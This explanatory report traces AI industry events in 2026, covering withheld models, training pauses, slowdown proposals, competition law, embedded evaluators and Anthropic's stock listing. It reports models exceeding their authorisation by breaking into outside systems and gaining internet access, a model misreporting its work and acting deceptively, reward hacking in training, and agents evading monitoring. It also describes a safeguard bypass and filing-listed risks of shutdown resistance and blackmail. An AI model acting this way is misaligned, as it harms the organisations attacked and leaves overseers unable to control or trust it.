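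Officials also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department call them when it needed an exception, which would be hard to do during an attack. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. A commander may reasonably want a model that doesn't refuse such requests. Lin, however, found that outside the contract talks, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

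Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Its warning that Claude cannot reliably choose targets is a technical judgement, and the military has reason to take it seriously because Anthropic trained and tested the model and knows many of the ways it fails. Whether lawful surveillance threatens democracy is a political question that Anthropic has no special authority to answer. The company can still decline to sell a service it thinks is wrong, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

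One supplier's refusal can't block a policy if the customer can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did the same day. If every company capable of doing the work set the same limits, they could block a policy that elected officials had lawfully chosen, and the government's objection would be much stronger. Even then, the government would have little reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The Washington ruling doesn't permit a ban that broad. But if the ruling stands, any company that sets limits on military use will risk losing business from defence contractors as well as its own contract.

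### Why the refusal says little about slowing down

Refusing the Pentagon two uses of its models did not slow Anthropic's research. The company kept training models and announced Mythos less than six weeks after Hegseth's deadline. Giving up the customer reduced its revenue somewhat but not its computing power or research time, and the contract its rivals gained did not give them a technical lead. The refusal also did not reduce the dangers from the model itself, such as theft of its weights or sabotage by the model.

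Anthropic's willingness to refuse the Pentagon is weak evidence that it would hold back a profitable model, because delaying a model costs a company sales to all its customers, not just one. The suspension of Fable 5 affected every customer, but the government caused it. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause on the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum.

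## Paused training and withheld models in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model yet, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to most of its customers. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused parts of their training, and OpenAI had cancelled a model shortly before its planned release. These decisions held back whole models or the research behind them, unlike Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon.

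### Mythos Preview for selected customers

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, citing a "large increase in capabilities" in the model's system card, which reports the company's tests of the model. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, an ability that could help maintainers fix the software but also help attackers break into it.

Anthropic therefore gave defenders access first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven organisations joined the company at launch, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds competing models. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It also promised up to $100 million in free use and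 $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The blog hybridhorizons points out that Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause from that policy about six weeks earlier.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so restricting access could only give defenders a head start. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

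A week later Anthropic released the safeguarded version, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The new safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, but within three days of the launch the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass them.

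Anthropic has since sold each new model of this class in two forms, Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations it has vetted. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the preview's price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Karnofsky had predicted that a company insisting on such logs would lose some business. Anthropic is developing a way to monitor data that stays on the customer's own systems. Meanwhile, it lets some vetted security customers keep their existing agreements, under which it stores none of their data.

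### GPT-6 Astra without its strongest cyber functions

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

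OpenAI began selling the model two days later. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release to a limited set of organisations that day and to all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. OpenAI restricted only the advanced cybersecurity functions, which went first to a small group of testers. It planned to add more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic had withheld a whole model in April, so OpenAI's approach cost much less in lost sales. It also depends more on the safeguards in the version that everyone can buy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent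 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59 percent

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so an attacker's true chance of success may be much lower. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

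### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could restart.

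On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold and resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

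OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more thoroughly and extend its monitoring. It had previously monitored the runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. If the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and pointed to its finding about Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, it had committed to pausing development of a Critical model until it had worked out further protections. But two weeks later it wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems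 more secure.

The incident is a more likely cause of OpenAI's two-week training pause than the framework. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, in wording that suggests it was already over. If so, it had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August. The finding about Astra may still explain why the largest run waited longer. If the framework did cause the pause, this was the first time a frontier company had stopped training because its own safety policy required it.

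In September a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted any training, evaluation or other use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This pause covered more of the company's work than the August one but was probably shorter. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

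Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs are enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

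### What Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some environments still awaited a manual review or a better monitoring system. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says this training pause was probably smaller than OpenAI's, but that is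 a guess because Anthropic did not say what share of its training it had stopped.

Pausing the tests also had a downside for safety, because outside testers have less time to test the model unless the company also delays the release. Anthropic let the testers resume after asking them to adopt new precautions, such as checking before each test that the model can't reach anything outside the test and monitoring the model in real time.

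### The Astra model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its main model, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

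The model had improved in another respect, giving up less often before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles and still stays within its limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to correct the behaviour with further reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore lost some training work and a launch date, but not its investment in the base model.

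OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, its list of safety documents, includes October updates to the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a more efficient model for everyday work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money.

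It is unclear how far OpenAI fixed the problems with GPT-6.1. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may be far more reliable than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI has not published a standard that the cancelled model failed and the new one passed.

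### What the delays cost

Most of the delays were short:

| What the company held back | Length of the delay |
|---|---|
| General release of a Mythos-class model | About two months, from early April to 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most four weeks after the warning of 7 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
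| An improved Astra | Two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned October date |

The revenue that a company loses by releasing a model late is roughly

R × u × w / 52

where R is its yearly revenue at the current rate, u is the fraction by which the new model would have raised that revenue, and w is the delay in weeks. Suppose OpenAI earns at a rate of $70 billion a year and an improved Astra would have added 5 percent. A delay of seven weeks would then cost about $470 million, or 0.7 percent of a year's revenue. The 5 percent is invented, and the company would also save the cost of serving the extra customers.

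OpenAI's reported run rate rose during these pauses, from more than $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion at the end of September. Axios took the September figure from unnamed sources, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even if both are right, they don't show that pausing costs a company nothing, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it stopped training their successors. It also launched GPT-6 Astra between the two reports, so part of the increase may have come from a model it had delayed in August. A pause in training can help current sales if the company can use the idle chips to serve customers.

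The loss from a training pause comes later, when the next model arrives late or is weaker than it would have been. If customers worth 2 percent of a $70 billion run rate moved to a competitor and stayed there for a year, OpenAI would lose $1.4 billion, three times as much as in the earlier example.

There is no clear sign of such a loss yet, because the lead changes often. On one coding test in Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent, compared with 32.4 for Fable 5.1 and 49.1 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Each company chose which tests to publish. Both were also slowing down in August, so, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone.

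Some of the new safeguards will keep costing money long after the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a run that used $100 million of computing power would now use about $120 million. The company wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

### Why the companies held back

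The companies say they acted because the risks were serious. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the clearest support for this claim, because no rule required it and it kept the company's best model from most paying customers for two months.

A shortage of chips might also explain that decision, since the high price suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have been able to serve it to everyone. But a company that only wanted to limit demand could have raised the price further and would have had little reason to give away up to $100 million of use. A shortage also can't explain why either company stopped training, because stopping freed chips.

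Publicity is a more plausible motive for the announcements than for the pauses. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells investors and customers how capable the model is. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and mentioned a test based on the Hugging Face incident in its launch announcement. But few companies would want to attract attention by admitting that their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

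Those organisations could sue, and governments could impose restrictions. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. The Commerce Department had already shown in June that it could take a model off the market. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the government about the Astra delay voluntarily, though a company might volunteer a delay to avoid an order. Fear of lawsuits and regulation would explain the training pauses well, because both companies focused on preventing further break-ins.

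The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra has a simpler commercial explanation. Businesses use agents to do work without constant supervision, and they have little use for one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The cancellation is weak evidence of caution by Karnofsky's test, because a purely commercial company would probably have made the same decision. It is also little evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a model that is reliable for customers but dangerous to everyone else.

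### Whether anyone stopped before an incident

The training pauses of August and September came after models had already accessed systems they shouldn't have. OpenAI delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 because of its own tests, before customers had the models. But such tests can only help with dangers they detect. In its later study of the July incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

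In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing the assigned tasks, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than the company could check them. Reviewers found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and the company removed those until they were fixed. This was not a pause in training, because the company could still train models on the remaining environments.

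That month Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would cost less than $40 million. Delaying the features may have cost more. Anthropic took these measures months before it described them publicly in August, when it needed to show that it had been careful, so publicity is unlikely to have been the main reason.

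An experiment supports Anthropic's concern about faulty environments. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked other organisations' systems to complete its tasks. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The result suggests that the work in April addressed a cause of dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only one.

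The July incidents happened in tests run by other organisations, which the spring measures largely did not cover. Anthropic had monitored some dangerous tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Both companies already knew how to monitor their models, but they extended that monitoring only after the break-ins had made the consequences of leaving it out obvious.

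The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November was the closest to a purely precautionary pause, since he said no particular safety problem had prompted it. But Anthropic had already had several incidents by then, and both companies were publicly calling for a joint slowdown.

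## Proposals that all companies slow down together

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on. If all its rivals slowed down equally, customers would have no better model to switch to, and investors would have no faster company to fund. The companies would still earn money from new models later than they could have, and the public would wait longer for any medicines or other benefits those models brought.

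Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In that case, only an enforceable rule helps them slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, reliable information about rivals might be enough when the danger is moderate.

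### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. They wrote that society might need more time to deal with new risks, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

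The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and about a quarter of the signatories are anonymous. Because Google has many times as many employees as Anthropic, a much smaller share of its staff signed. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

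Signing the letter did not commit anyone to a delay. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask for one yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate in Washington. Still, the letter counts against Holden Karnofsky's 2025 view that few people in the industry wanted to slow down and were held back only by fear of doing it alone. Several research leaders at the largest companies had now publicly described the pressure not to slow down alone. According to Axios, Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

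### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowdown should begin. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

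People had proposed pauses since 2023, but Amodei thinks nobody could have used the time well then. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two to work on today's models. He may undervalue the earlier period, since researchers developed useful safety techniques on weaker models, including training with human feedback.

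He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
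3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and work out how to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Without evaluators, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit, though evaluators alone don't slow a company down.

Altman supported the essay and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would do little about the dangers that worried Amodei, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test and a company can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

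### Who objects, and why

President Trump refused to slow AI down. He replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, a country that slows down gives its rivals a chance to overtake it.

Amodei shares some of this concern. He wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports to China while it seeks an agreement on safety, and he believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Chip restrictions help preserve the lead that would make an American slowdown tolerable, but they also give China a reason to distrust an American offer of a safety agreement. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI. The White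 House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

Mark Zuckerberg considers an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary and puts more weight on what each company does for itself. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he wrote that companies' promises of internal controls and several layers of audits "should give people more confidence" in their technology. Such controls can catch faults if staff have time to use them, but they don't remove the pressure to shorten tests when a rival is about to release a model.

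Other critics think the leading companies want protection from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies because only rich, established ones could afford to comply. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei made his proposal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection therefore supports public rules rather than a continued race.

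Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on the rule. If every company had to cut its rate of progress by half, the leader would stay ahead and could sell its existing models for longer before better ones replaced them. If the rule applied only to models above a certain level of capability, it would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Small companies would be mostly unaffected until they reached that level. Amodei has proposed a rule that would bind Anthropic too, but this does not remove the suspicion of self-interest, because Anthropic may be one of the companies that gains from it.

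### What competition law allows

Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as unlawful without examining whether they did any good. If AI companies agreed to train smaller models or release them later, a court might treat their agreement the same way. Companies that violate the Act can face large fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

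A concern for safety is not a dependable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and a private association could not decide that competition itself was harmful.

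Governments have also acted against companies that slowed technology down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. Under European Union law, competitors may not agree to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A court could treat AI companies differently because they would be holding back technology that might cause harm, rather than technology that reduces it, but no company can count on that.

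Other kinds of cooperation are much safer under US law:

| What the companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to slow down, even if it expects others to follow | Low, provided there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask the government for a law that would limit all of them | Low, because the law protects petitions to the government |
| They share security flaws, incidents and methods of testing | Fairly low if they leave out prices, release dates and training plans |
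| They carry out safety research together | Courts weigh the benefits against the harm, and a 1984 law limits damages for joint research that companies report to the government |
| They agree on release dates, the size of training runs or a rate of progress | High without legal authority |

The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model falls in the first row, because each firm watches the other and neither signs anything. But a real chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if a named rival does the same may be inviting the rival to make an unlawful agreement. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the truck-rental company U-Haul for inviting a competitor to raise prices, although it did not allege that the competitor had agreed.

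Congress could solve the problem by setting a limit itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. It could also exempt from competition law any agreements that a government agency approves and supervises. The Defense Production Act sets a precedent by giving companies a defence against competition claims when they take part in a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

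Encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices said that government officials knew of their scheme and had approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had set. AI companies that agreed at the White House to limit their pace of development would risk the same ruling.

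Amodei prefers legislation partly because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast companies develop AI, both to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wants to let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. In his commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz supports these aims but doubts that requiring risk assessments would have much effect, because an unwilling company could comply on paper. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate.

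### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on safety controls. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signers were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

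The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
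4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal and the outside reviewers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Two companies can therefore both report passing an audit even if one faced much harder tests.

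The accord also sets no limit on how fast a company can make its models more capable. A company could complete all four layers and still double the speed of its research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The lack of a speed limit probably made it possible for both Amodei and Zuckerberg to sign. It also helps the companies avoid their greatest risk under competition law, because sharing safety standards is much easier to defend than agreeing on a speed.

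### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that its first partner for embedded evaluation would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly at first, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

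On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to rule out evaluators that have other significant business with frontier companies, or whose payment depends on what they find. Even an evaluator that is paid the same whatever it finds may hesitate to upset such a large client.

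METR, which also sent evaluators to Anthropic, used its own funding and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. For example, METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic.

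By 15 October, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove details in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those Anthropic sought earlier, when it and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

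OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. The week before, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If other employees believe them, they may be afraid to speak openly to evaluators, which would make on-site access much less useful. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were right to let evaluators in but had not given them the full access promised.

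### Measuring the speed of unreleased models

A limit on releases would be easy to check because everyone can see when a new model goes on sale, but a limit on development would be harder to check because a company's strongest model may be available only to its own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, therefore recommends as its main remedy that outside auditors get secure access to information that companies don't publish, so that companies are no longer "grading their own homework".

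Evaluators also need to know what to measure. Compute is the most obvious choice, because large training runs need many chips and much electricity, but better methods can speed up a company's progress without more of either. Suppose a company's training compute quadruples every year while better methods make each unit three times as effective. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold. A rule that allows compute only to double would cut this to sixfold. If AI then helps researchers find improvements that make each unit six times as effective, growth returns to twelvefold, although the company has obeyed the rule. Such improvements can be in a model's architecture, which METR's team normally cannot see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will try to share these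 details when the stakes are high enough.

A November study by METR suggests that outsiders can measure progress more directly. METR examined test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the company's estimates of progress, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own. The study began before Amodei's essay and was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

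Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published study. McCandlish said the detail would have been commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Such cuts may be acceptable in a voluntary report, but a company fined for breaking a speed limit would want to see the calculation, and its rivals would want to know that the same calculation applied to everyone. A government agency could keep the full figures confidential and publish only whether each company had complied. This would also reduce the competition-law risk of passing one company's training plans to another.

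Such reports would have to cover every company near the frontier. METR's staff can tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is slowing down, but Anthropic also needs to know what OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are doing before it can safely slow down. The reports would have to cover foreign developers too, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's inspectors use its country's best models as freely as an employee can.

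## Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and in November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks, and investors can sue if the document misleads them. Anthropic therefore had to explain in its prospectus how it expects to profit from a technology it considers dangerous.

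### The sale and the share price

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced eight days earlier. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies that make chips or rent out computing power, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that the seven co-founders sold 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion, in the public sale. Anthropic sold the other 956.4 million.

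Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, counting the shares it still owes to employees and others. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*, the price fell to a low of about $73 a few days later and rose to a high of $125 in December.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic writes that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. It also says that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which limits how well the company can judge their safety.

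Anthropic tells investors that it could delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even when that hurts shareholders in the near term (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Wang and Soni (2026) read a September draft of the filing for Reuters and found that it did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its return was unclear. Earlier that month, the company had said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Gan's race model assumes that safety gets 5 percent of all compute, and Anthropic's share is probably lower than that once the compute that serves customers is included.

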